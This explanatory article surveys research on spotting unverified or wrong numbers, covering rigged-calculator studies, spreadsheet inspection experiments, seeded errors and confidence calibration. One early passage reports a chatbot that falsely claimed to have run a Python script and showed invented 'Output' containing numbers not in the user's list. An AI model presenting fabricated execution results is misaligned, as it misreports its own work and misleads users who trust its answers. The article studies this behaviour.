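# Detecting unverified numerical answers without independent recomputation

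## What is an unverified number, and how is the skill of spotting one measured?

People accept most of the numbers they meet, such as a spreadsheet total, a percentage in a report or a chatbot's answer to a sum, without recalculating them. An *unverified number* is a number presented as a result that nobody has checked and no known computation supports. It may still be correct. Research on how people handle such numbers comes from fields including spreadsheet auditing, medication safety, the psychology of visual search and, more recently, the study of how people use artificial intelligence. Most of it measures how often people notice that a number is wrong. That is a separate question from whether anyone checked the number, and answering one often helps little with the other.

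Suppose the treasurer of a walking club writes to its fourteen members that a weekend away cost £1,386, or £99 each. Another member may have added up the costs and reached the same, correct total. Or she may have added them up and approved a wrong total, perhaps because she worked from the treasurer's typed list, in which a food bill of £132 had become £123. If nobody checked the total, it could still be either right or wrong.

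Checked numbers are wrong more often than one might expect. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites a simulation in which emergency and critical care nurses prepared drugs for a patient with sepsis. A single check caught 9% of the dosing errors, and a double check by two people caught only 33%.

A lucky guess looks the same on the page as a computed value. The treasurer could have typed £1,386 from a vague memory of last year's trip or added the receipts twice with a calculator, and the message to members would be identical. A reader can recognise an unverified number only from evidence of how it was produced, such as a spreadsheet cell that holds a formula instead of typed digits, a second person's own addition, or an *execution record*, which is a log of code and output made by the software that ran the code.

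### Wrong, unverified and fabricated

Chatbots can make unverified numbers harder to spot. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model, a program that generates text a fragment at a time using patterns it learned from a very large amount of text. The model may write the digits of an answer just as it writes any other text, or it may pass the sum to a program, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter, and copy out the result. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction between models that rely on their own parameters (the values set by training) and models that use outside tools. Some chatbots answer sums without saying which method they used.

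A number can also come with a false account of its origin. One form of this is *fabricated execution*, a false claim in a model's reply that it ran a calculation or program. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, read 754 conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could not run code. One user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The reply contained a Python script followed by a block headed "Output" with two combinations. Both added up to 389, but one used a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list.

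Whether an answer is fabricated is a separate question from whether it is wrong. For short teaching exercises, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a model can often predict correctly what a program would print, but its claim to have run the program is still false. In another of the conversations, the chatbot calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, where the conventional answer is roughly 255, but it didn't claim to have run anything. That answer was wrong without being fabricated, and it was also unverified until somebody compared it with the textbook value. The technology in these chats is out of date, since OpenAI began offering a Python interpreter with its GPT-4 model in 2023, but the distinction still applies.

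### From a glance to a full recalculation

*Independent recomputation* means deriving the number again from the inputs without relying on the original working. ISMP requires two people to check separately, neither knowing the other's result. If a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to confirm, the check is no longer independent, because the colleague now expects to see five units. In a 2016 study cited in ISMP's guidance, however, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential, and three quarters preferred to do the check together. Two people working separately will rarely make the same random slip, but an unclear label can still mislead them both.

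Most checks take much less work than redoing the calculation, which means going back to the receipts. The quickest is a glance, which confirms that the club's figure has a currency sign and roughly the expected number of digits. Testing plausibility takes some outside knowledge, such as that £99 is a believable price for two nights in a hostel with transport but £990 is not. Testing consistency means comparing the number with others that it has to fit, and fourteen shares of £99 do make £1,386. Reading the working takes longer, because the member goes down the treasurer's list and checks whether fourteen beds for two nights at £31 come to £868, and whether the £395 minibus and the £123 food bill belong there.

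Only checking the receipts reveals the error in the miscopied food bill, because the total is plausible, the shares fit it, and the list adds up. Failing a consistency test proves that something is wrong somewhere, but an answer can pass and still contain any error that leaves the tested relation intact.

Professional auditors use a similar scale. The PCAOB oversees the audits of public companies in the United States, and its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, distinguishes analytical procedures, which examine whether figures relate to each other plausibly, from recalculation, which checks the arithmetic. In reperformance, the auditor goes further and independently repeats a procedure that company staff carried out. Adding up the treasurer's list again would be recalculation, and starting from the receipts would be closer to reperformance. The standard also covers inquiry, which is asking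 people, but answers from company staff are not sufficient evidence by themselves.

People settle for less than a full check because a full check takes so much work. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, put commercial inspection of a spreadsheet at about 50 hours per person on average, for a team of three to five. They add that properly testing a complex spreadsheet's results may require building a second spreadsheet.

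### Planting errors to count the misses

Measuring how many errors a check misses requires knowing how many there were, and real documents don't come with that count. In 2008, Powell, Baker and Lawson reported on 50 spreadsheets from working organisations. Software tools caught about 80% of the errors found in the study. But as Aurigemma and Panko point out, nobody established what share of all the errors the study had found, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how many the tools missed.

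In a seeded-error experiment, experimenters plant a known number of errors, called *seeded errors*, in a document, give it to reviewers, and count how many each reviewer flags. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong items that a reviewer flags as wrong.

The method comes from software testing, where Mills introduced it in 1972 to estimate how many errors remained in a program. One tester planted errors and a colleague searched for them. Suppose the colleague finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 9 unplanted ones. If those 9 are also 60% of the unplanted errors, the program started with 9 / 0.6 = 15 of them and still contains 6.

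That inference holds only if planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. They are often easier, because people who plant errors tend to choose simple ones. In software, the method has predicted the number of remaining easy errors well but the number of hard ones badly. Aurigemma and Panko therefore ran a test without planted errors, on 44 spreadsheets in which business students had made 97 errors by accident. Human inspectors found 54 of them (56%), about the same share as in experiments with planted errors. The two software tools they tested usefully flagged an error on only 5 of 970 opportunities, whereas several tools had scored between 27% and 84% in an earlier test with planted errors. The two tests used different tools, so the comparison is loose. The gap probably arose because in 81 of the 97 errors the student had the wrong plan before typing anything, and a wrong plan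 may leave no trace in the cell for a program to detect.

Detection rates also depend on the severity of the planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and had AI systems review them. Almost every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. A reviewer's detection rate can therefore change a lot when it is measured on a different set of errors.

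### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

A reviewer who marks every number as wrong has a detection rate of 100%. The *false alarm rate*, the share of correct items that a reviewer flags as wrong, distinguishes this reviewer from a skilled one.

Experiments do not always report the false alarm rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many sound passages the best system also flagged. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both the detection rate and the precision of an AI checker of scientific papers, where precision is the share of its flags that are right. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Researchers also examined 316 mistakes it had flagged in published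 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Precision depends on how common errors are in the material as well as on the false alarm rate, so neither can be calculated from the other alone.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 numbers, 5% of which are wrong, with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
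| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 125 of the 1,000 numbers (12.5%). Only 30 of those (24%) are wrong, so about three-quarters of the flags fall on correct numbers. Of the 875 numbers that pass, 20 (2.3%) are wrong. The review has cut the error rate among accepted numbers by a little more than half, from 5% to 2.3%.

Two of the assumed rates have some support from published research. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports errors in 1% to 5% of simple actions such as calculating or writing, and in an average of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies of spreadsheet building. It also reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet inspection experiments. The 10% false alarm rate has no such support and is only illustrative.

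In general, let p be the share of numbers that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Then:

- share of flagged numbers that are wrong = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)
- share of passed numbers that are wrong = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If f equals d, both expressions reduce to p. Someone who flags 60% of all numbers at random also detects 60% of the errors, on average, but the flags give no information about which numbers are wrong.

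The value of p can be much higher than 5% for a bottom-line total, because an error in any cell it depends on carries through to it. At Panko's error rate of 3.9% per cell, a total that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of being wrong, assuming errors are independent and never cancel out. If the same reviewer judged such totals at the same rates, 43% of those that passed would still be wrong.

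Detection and false alarm rates also tend to rise and fall together. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, splits a reviewer's performance into sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong items from right ones, and the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling an item wrong. Lowering the threshold produces more detections and more false alarms with no gain in skill. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a forbidden item in a scanned bag. When targets become rare, miss rates can climb from 10% to 30% or 40%, usually with fewer false alarms, mainly because people raise their threshold. Searching images differs from checking figures, and in some of the experiments the shift appeared only when people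 received feedback on their accuracy. Even so, a detection rate measured in an experiment where half the numbers are wrong may well not hold where one number in twenty is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Some answers come with a *stated confidence*, in words or as a percentage, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

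| | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Cleo | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |

The two measures come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to compare confidence with accuracy. To calculate expected calibration error, one groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Ben's is 0.6 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.85 − 0| = 0.37. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and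 1 is perfect. Cleo's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 17/24, or 0.71.

Yona and colleagues use Ann's case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. Her 60% is accurate, but it doesn't show which sums to check if someone has time to redo only four of the ten. Ben is badly overconfident, but anyone who saw all ten of his percentages and redid the four lowest would find every error.

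## Do people notice when a calculator gives a wrong result?

A calculator displays every answer in the same way, with no indication of confidence, so users must judge an answer from the problem and the number alone. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, secretly programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers and measured how often users became suspicious.

The researchers told students they were helping pilot-test a tutoring program. Each student solved a short set of problems with a calculator available and answered 28 other questions that measured *numeracy*, a working grasp of mathematical ideas such as proportion and probability. On the third and fifth calculator problems, the calculator was rigged to show a wrong answer however often the student typed the problem in. Some students saw the problems in abstract form ("What is 1,994 minus 1,942?"). Others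 saw concrete versions, in which the same subtraction gave a grandmother's age and a division gave the cost of a university credit hour.

LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious on a problem if, after seeing the wrong answer, the student either entered the right answer instead or typed the calculation in again. Retyping it is not independent recomputation, because the same calculator repeats the error. A student who retyped the subtraction and then accepted the wrong age still counted as suspicious, so the share of students who rejected the answer may be lower than the published rates.

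### Three studies with a rigged calculator

In Study 1, 240 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used a calculator. It gave correct answers to half of them, and for the other half it added 15% to the right answer and rounded the result. Study 2 had 120 undergraduates at Texas Tech University, and its calculator added 120%, because errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had raised little suspicion in pilot tests. It also gave two answers that broke a basic rule of arithmetic, a product with the wrong sign and a product that was far too large. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 122 students and a prize for good performance.

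The table gives the share of students who showed suspicion, among those who used the calculator on the problem.

| Problem | Right answer | Displayed answer | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 15% added | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | | |
| Tuition, 15% added | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | | |
| Age, 120% added | 52 | 114 | | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Tuition, 120% added | 563.83 | about 1,240 | | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
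| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

When the calculator gave correct results, only 2 of 120 students retyped the age problem and nobody retyped the tuition problem. Students rarely rechecked, but when they did, it was nearly always because something was wrong. Even fewer reported a problem, with only 4 of the 120 students who had the rigged calculator mentioning one in the comment box at the end of Study 1. In the two later studies, where the errors were much larger, 39% and 44% did.

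Press coverage reported the results slightly differently. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) correctly gives a total of 482 undergraduates, but 120 of them never saw a wrong answer. It also says 47% of students did not question an age of 114. That figure seems to come from Study 3, where the paper prints a suspicion rate of 52.21%. The paper's own count, 53 of 96, is 55.2%, which leaves 45% unsuspicious. In Study 2, 39% were unsuspicious. The paper makes a similar error on the tuition problem, printing 38.30% for 28 of 94 students instead of 29.8%. The paper also gives the grandmother's birth year in Study 2 as 1945, but adding 120% to the age of someone born then would give 108. An age of 114 fits 1942, the year in Study 1.

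A bigger problem with the news account is that it says all these students were told a woman's age, when about half saw only a subtraction. LaCour and colleagues don't give separate counts for the two versions, but concrete wording greatly increased suspicion in Studies 2 and 3, so students who read about a 114-year-old grandmother almost certainly questioned her age more often than the combined figures suggest.

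### What made students suspicious

Numeracy predicted suspicion in all three studies. Based on the paper's coefficients, each extra point on the 28-question test raised the odds of suspicion on the age and tuition problems by 13% to 27%. More numerate students were no less likely to use the calculator, even for −9 × −7, so their advantage was in how they reacted to its answers.

Concrete wording made no detectable difference in Study 1 but multiplied the odds of suspicion about eightfold in Study 2. Study 3 also found an increase, but its estimate of more than a hundredfold is too large to take literally from 90 students. The likely reason for the change is that knowledge of the world helps only when the wrong answer conflicts with it, and a grandmother could believably be 60 but not 114.

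The size of the error mattered less than it appears to in the table. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, raising the error from 15% to 120% had no detectable effect on students who saw abstract problems. The rise in suspicion came from students who saw concrete problems. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the students in Study 1 attended a different university, but it suggests that without a concrete context, an answer of 114 looks about as acceptable as 60.

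Difficulty best explains the gap between the age and tuition problems. Hanson and Hogan (2000), in *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, asked 77 college students for quick estimates. The students did well on most sums and differences of whole numbers but poorly on multiplying and dividing decimals. Someone who can't estimate 0.5 × 0.9 has no estimate to compare with a calculator's wrong answer of 3.45.

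LaCour and colleagues also delayed the calculator's answer by four seconds, hoping students would start estimating while they waited. The delay had no detectable effect.

### Earlier experiments with good estimators

*An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) summarises a 1980 study by the mathematics educators Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt, who selected students and adults who were good at estimating. The participants made an estimate, then checked it on a calculator rigged to give wrong answers. They usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong. Craghead's summary gives no counts or error sizes, so the result can't be compared with the 21% or the 61%.

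LaCour and colleagues trace their method to a 1984 project report by Robert Reys and a 1998 study by Glasgow and Reys, *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students*. They describe both as tests of how much highly numerate people defer to calculators.

The 1980 result can be reconciled with the finding that numeracy helps if numerate people are more suspicious than others but still defer most of the time. The older study also distinguishes two ways of missing an error. A person may have no expectation of the answer, which is probably common, since earlier research cited by LaCour and colleagues found that students almost never estimate before calculating. Or they may have a sound expectation and abandon it when the calculator shows something different. Teaching people to estimate would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

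### How people reject a sum without working it out

People have quick ways of recognising a wrong answer. Psychologists study them with verification tasks, in which a participant sees an equation such as 6 × 4 = 23 and presses a key for true or false as fast as possible. Participants reject some wrong answers faster than others, which gives psychologists clues about how they do it.

One cue that a result is wrong is its size. In an experiment reported in *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties*, participants took 583 milliseconds on average to reject a product far from the right one and 606 milliseconds to reject a near one. They were also more accurate on the far ones, at 97%. But this doesn't prove that they skipped the calculation, because someone who has already worked out 24 may still need longer to tell it from 23 than from 50.

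The odd-even rule gives better evidence of a shortcut. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, and a sum of two numbers is odd only if exactly one of them is. Krueger and Hallford studied the rule for sums in *Why 2 + 2 = 5 looks so wrong* (1984), and Krueger studied it for products two years later. According to *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*, people usually reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22. If they judged by size alone, they would reject 23 more slowly, because it is closer to the right answer.

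The final digit can also reveal an error. A whole number multiplied by 5 must end in 5 or 0, and Lemaire and Reder (1999) studied this rule together with the odd-even rule. Other cues come from how an operation changes a number. *Implicit Learning of Arithmetic Regularities Is Facilitated by Proximal Contrast* gives the example of 225 ÷ 15 = 345, which people can reject at once because dividing 225 by 15 can't give a larger number.

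The same work contrasts this with 225 ÷ 15 = 13, which is much harder to dismiss because it is consistent with all three cues. It is close to the right answer, 15. It is odd, as it has to be, and multiplying its final digit by the divisor's (3 × 5 = 15) gives the 5 at the end of 225.

Many of the errors that people make in practice are hard to notice. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* reports that most wrong answers to simple multiplications are multiples of one of the numbers in the problem, as in 8 × 4 = 28, and tend to be close to the right answer. Wrong answers with both features are also harder to reject than unrelated ones. Errors in longer numbers can be even less obvious. Deslis and Desli (2022), in *Does this Answer Make Sense?*, point out that 6,364 is plainly impossible for 7 × 9,092 but that 63,654 may look reasonable. The right answer is 63,644, so the wrong one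 has the right length, the right final digit and an error of less than 0.02%. A consistency test using digit sums would catch it, but that takes more than a glance.

Children also make more mistakes when the numbers are larger. In a verification task in *The influence of cardiorespiratory fitness on strategic, behavioral, and electrophysiological indices*, they rejected 82% of false answers when the problems had small numbers but only 74% when the numbers were larger. They also rejected about 19% of the true answers to the problems with larger numbers.

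Checking the size, the odd-even rule or the final digit would have given students little help with the rigged answers in Study 1. LaCour and colleagues find it surprising that students accepted 60 as the difference between 1,994 and 1,942 although it ends in 0 "rather than an even number", but 0 is even, and so is the correct difference. Only the final digit reveals the error, because 4 minus 2 is 2. The final digit doesn't help with the tuition problem, 6,766 ÷ 12, because multiplying the rigged answer, 648, by 12 also gives a number ending in 6. A student would have had to estimate, for example by noticing that 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600, so 6,766 ÷ 12 must be smaller.

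The later errors broke simpler rules. Two numbers below 1 can't have a product of 3.45, and two negative numbers can't have a negative product. But LaCour and colleagues found no consistent sign that errors that broke such rules were more noticeable than wrong magnitudes.

All these cues compare an answer with the numbers that went into it, so they can't reveal that those numbers are wrong, as with the walking club's miscopied food bill, or that the user has chosen the wrong operation. In Studies 2 and 3, the calculator worked properly on one problem, which was to simplify −5.25². By convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in Study 2. Most of the others squared 5.25 correctly but then made the result positive because they believed the two minus signs cancelled out. A check based on the same belief would not have caught this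 error.

### Did the students have any reason to look?

The students in these experiments were earning course credit, and probably none had ever owned a calculator that subtracted wrongly. They might have checked the results more carefully if they'd had something at stake or a reason to doubt the calculator.

Study 3 was a weak test of the first possibility. LaCour and colleagues promised $5 gift cards to 12 students drawn from the top 15% of scorers, or about 49 cents per participant. Numeracy scores were about two points higher than in the earlier studies, which the researchers take as a sign that the prize worked. Some of that gain could be due to differences between the samples, since many students in the comparison group attended the other university. Suspicion did not rise detectably overall. The prize also rewarded good scores in general and gave students no hint that the calculator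 made errors. The result makes it unlikely that mild boredom explains the misses, but it is weak evidence about how an accountant who could lose a job over a wrong total would behave.

Trust in the calculator is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it is mostly justified. The Open University's *Rounding and estimation* course tells learners that calculators always give the correct result for what is entered and that any errors are the operator's. Someone who believes this and sees a surprising answer should doubt their own estimate first, as the good estimators did in 1980. Trusting a chatbot in the same way is less justified, because it may write the digits of an answer without calculating anything.

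Even a perfect calculator gives wrong answers to people who press the wrong keys, which is why the course recommends making a rough estimate. A student who typed 7,766 instead of 6,766 in the tuition problem would get 647.17 from a working calculator, almost the same as the rigged answer of 648. Even students who fully trusted the calculator therefore had reason to check their typing, yet 93% of those who used it on that problem in Study 1 neither retyped the calculation nor corrected the answer. The cover story should also have encouraged some doubt, since software in a pilot test often has faults. Students who became suspicious of the age problem went on using the calculator as often as everyone else.

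In other studies, participants knew they were judging whether results were right. Deslis and Desli gave 80 adults and 80 fifth-graders in Greece finished multiplications and divisions, such as 74.8 ÷ 3 = 26.2, and asked whether each result could be correct. They also set word problems whose answers had to make practical sense. The adults did better than the children on both tasks. They also did better on the word problems than on the bare calculations, much as concrete wording helped LaCour's students. Participants relied more on memorised rules and procedures than on thinking about what the numbers meant, although only thinking about meaning was associated with more correct answers.

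Deslis and Desli also describe a 2004 study by Menon in which 750 students aged 13 to 17 had to put the missing decimal point into the output of a calculator that they knew was broken. It displayed 15.24 × 4.5 as 6858, and only 41% of the students placed the point correctly. The usual rule of counting decimal places gives 6.858, which is wrong because the display had dropped a zero from the end. Multiplying 15 by 4 gives 60, so the answer must be 68.58, but only about half of the students chose to estimate.

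## How many errors do people find by reading a spreadsheet?

Someone reading a small spreadsheet alone usually finds only half to two-thirds of its errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2014), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, give a pooled figure of 63% of seeded errors, from eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants. Readers miss the rest even though a spreadsheet gives them far more to check than a calculator's display does. They can see the inputs, labels and intermediate results, and can click on a cell to see its formula. People in spreadsheet experiments also know they are looking for errors, unlike the students with the rigged calculator.

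### One reader and three readers

One of those experiments also tested how much adding readers helps. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 undergraduates in information systems a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors. He borrowed his method from software companies, where a team reads a program line by line without running it. Each student first inspected the spreadsheet alone, and Panko took steps to stop them from hurrying. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three.

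Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. The whole gain came from pooling the members' individual lists. No group found an error that all three members had missed on their own, and one group dropped an error that a member had already found. The students were also overconfident when they worked alone.

Three readers' combined lists should have included more than 83% of the errors. If each reader had a 63% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, all three would miss an error only 0.37³ = 5% of the time, and together they would find 95%. Panko's groups missed 17%, more than three times as many. The dropped error accounts for only 0.6 of a percentage point of the gap, because it was one of 160 chances (20 groups with eight errors each).

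The likely reason is that students tended to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and any one reader has a 96% chance of finding each easy error and a 30% chance of finding each hard one. A single reader finds 63% of the errors on average. Three readers find nearly all the easy errors but only 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the hard ones, which makes 83% overall. This mixture is enough to produce both of Panko's results. The split is invented, but it fits his observation that some types of error were especially hard to find and that pooling helped most with those. Differences in skill between students would not produce the shortfall by themselves if students were assigned to groups at random.

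Shared misses also make it hard to estimate how many errors remain. Panko complained in his 2016 review that nobody had asked several people to inspect the same working spreadsheet separately, which would have allowed such an estimate. The usual method estimates the total from the overlap between two readers' lists. Suppose there are 100 errors, in the same mixture of easy and hard ones, and two readers find 63 each, with about 51 on both lists. The second reader has found 51 of the first reader's 63 errors, or 81%. If she had also found 81% of all errors, the total would be 63 / 0.81 = 78. The two readers have found 75 between them, so they would conclude that about three remain, when the actual number is 25.

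### Does it help to see the formulas?

Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, tested whether the way a spreadsheet looks affects how many errors people find. They asked 113 volunteer MBA students to search a one-page spreadsheet for eight planted errors. Four groups had an ordinary version, on paper or on screen, with or without access to the formulas. A fifth had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

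Overall, the students found about 50% of the errors. Those with paper found more than those with only a screen, but they also took longer, which may explain some of the difference. Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference, and the special printout did not help people find errors. People who used it seemed to mark fewer correct items as wrong, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis.

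Surprisingly, the formulas didn't help. If a total leaves out the last row of a column, the formula shows it directly, whereas a reader with only the numbers would have to add up the column. Perhaps people could spot the eight errors from the numbers alone, or perhaps the students with formulas did not read them closely. Formulas are hard to read. Panko reports in *Thinking is Bad* (2008) that the students in his 1999 experiment found fewer of the errors in longer formulas. He still advises against checking only the long ones, because most spreadsheets contain many more short formulas, so most of the errors are probably in the short ones.

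Knowing a spreadsheet's subject may help people find errors more than knowing the software does. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, summarise an earlier experiment by Galletta and colleagues that used six simple spreadsheets. People with accounting expertise found more errors than the others, while spreadsheet experts worked faster but did not find more.

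### Why omissions are so hard to find

The average detection rate is 63%, but the rate differs greatly between types of error. Panko's 2008 paper draws on several studies to give rough rates for three types.

| Type of error | Example | Rough detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | Typing a wrong digit, pointing to the wrong cell | 85% to 99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong formula, or expressing the right one incorrectly | 40% to 60% |
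| Modelling error | Misunderstanding what the spreadsheet should do, leaving something out | About 0% |

Other experiments support the table's ranking of error types more than its detection rates. Powell and colleagues cite work by Teo and Lee-Partridge in which students found mechanical errors most easily, then errors of logic, then omissions. But in a 2004 study by Anderson, which Panko describes in his later review, experienced spreadsheet developers did much worse on simple errors than the people in the table. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest of 14 errors. Seven errors had detection rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14.

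The bottom row can't apply to wrong plans in general. In Aurigemma and Panko's earlier test with natural errors, 81 of the 97 errors came from a wrong plan, and human inspectors found 54 errors. Even if those 54 included all 16 of the other errors, the inspectors found at least 38 of the 81, or 47%. Some wrong plans produce a formula that looks odd to a careful reader, but an omission may leave nothing odd to notice.

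In the 1990s, Panko and Sprague used a task that shows the difficulty. A contractor wants a bid for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. A crew of two will work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour per person, plus 20% for benefits. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot, and the bid must include a 30% markup for profit. Labour costs 2 × 3 × 8 × $10 × 1.2 = $576 and rock costs 20 × 6 × 2 × $3 = $720, so the bid should be $1,684.80.

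If the person building the spreadsheet forgets that the crew has two members, the labour formula becomes 3 × 8 × $10 × 1.2 = $288, and the bid falls to $1,310.40, which is 22% too low. Someone reading the spreadsheet sees a sensible formula, a correct product and a believable price. To notice the missing worker, the reader must go back to the contractor's instructions and work out what the formula should include.

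People often leave out information they need to include. In Panko and Sprague's experiment, 53% of errors were omissions, nearly always of the crew size, number of days or hours per day. Panko attributes this to the task's wording, which gave all three in two short sentences. In another experiment with a different task, omissions made up 31% of errors. In 1987, Brown and Gould found errors in 44% of spreadsheets when they ignored omissions and in 63% when they counted them.

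An inspector who has only the finished spreadsheet can check whether it does what it appears to do, but not whether it does what the contractor asked for. Panko therefore wants an inspection to start with a meeting where the spreadsheet's author explains what it is for and how it works. Software teams already hold such meetings.

### Audits of working spreadsheets

The spreadsheets in these experiments are small. By comparison, the median spreadsheet among the 50 working ones that Powell and colleagues audited had five worksheets and 1,294 formulas. The auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering, with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet.

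They found 483 separate errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets. The errors affected 4,855 cells, or 1.79% of all cells with formulas. Not all of these cells gave a wrong number. In 2,111 of them, somebody had typed a number directly into a formula, which may do no harm until the number changes. Excluding those cells lowers the rate to 1.0%.

Other audits have had similar results. Aurigemma and Panko count nine studies since 1995 that found errors in 84% of 163 working spreadsheets. Panko's review lists 85 more intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditors over several days, which found errors in 94%. These percentages are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed.

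One clue is the kind of error the auditors found. Of the 483 errors in Powell's audit, only 13 (3%) were omissions and only six were wrong inputs. In the experiments where people built spreadsheets, omissions made up 31% or more of the errors. Powell's auditors had no access to the people who built the spreadsheets, so they often couldn't have known that something was missing. I think this explains most of the gap, though the audit can't settle it. People may also notice omissions in daily use and repair them, and Powell and colleagues suggest that working spreadsheets may improve over time.

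Errors discovered through their consequences are a different mix from those found in audits. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures between 1995 and 2026. In 71 of them, the main problem was a mistake in a formula, in data entry or in transferring data. Data entry was the main problem in 19 cases (16%), compared with 1% of the errors in Powell's audit. In 2024, for example, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because someone had entered a wrong date. Omissions also come to light this way. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential finding about public debt in 2010, and other researchers later discovered that a formula in their spreadsheet left five countries out of an average. In the 2024 British general election, officials in Putney announced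 a total that was missing 6,558 votes.

The collection contains mostly severe cases that reached the press, so it can't be used to estimate how common each type is. But it shows that errors that are hard to see in a spreadsheet can be obvious outside it. For example, a shifted row in an Excel file meant that California's Sutter County got roughly $105 million of state funding for education in 2026, when it should have got $25 million. The county noticed the extra money and returned it.

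### Do the laboratory results carry over?

Powell and colleagues doubt that results from students apply to working spreadsheets. Working spreadsheets are larger and more complicated, which should make errors harder to find. But their developers tend to know the subject better than students do and have more reason to care about the result, which should make errors easier to find. No study has measured the combined effect of these differences.

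The choice of seeded errors is a second problem. Aurigemma and Panko argue that experimenters should base it on a good classification of errors, the known frequency of each type and some knowledge of how visible each type is, and that earlier spreadsheet experiments did not meet these criteria. If Panko's rough rates are right, the same reader could find nearly all the errors in a spreadsheet seeded with typing slips but almost none in one seeded with omissions.

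People found 56% of the natural errors in Aurigemma and Panko's test, which is somewhat reassuring. But students had built those spreadsheets from a short word problem, so the result is weak evidence of how many errors people would find in a workbook with a thousand formulas.

Reading speed may also matter. Panko recommends that inspectors work for at most about an hour at a time and cover about 100 lines of code per hour, because they find fewer errors when they go faster. At that rate, reading all 1,294 formulas in Powell's median spreadsheet would take about 13 hours. But most of those formulas are copies. One program counted 105 distinct formulas in the median spreadsheet and another counted 193, which a person could read in an hour or two. The hard part is identifying which formulas are true copies, which software does well.

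### People and auditing software

Auditing programs search a spreadsheet for signs of trouble, such as a formula that refers to an empty cell. In Aurigemma and Panko's test with natural errors, two such programs did far worse than human readers, even though the test favoured the software. The five people who ran the programs already knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether the program had pointed to them.

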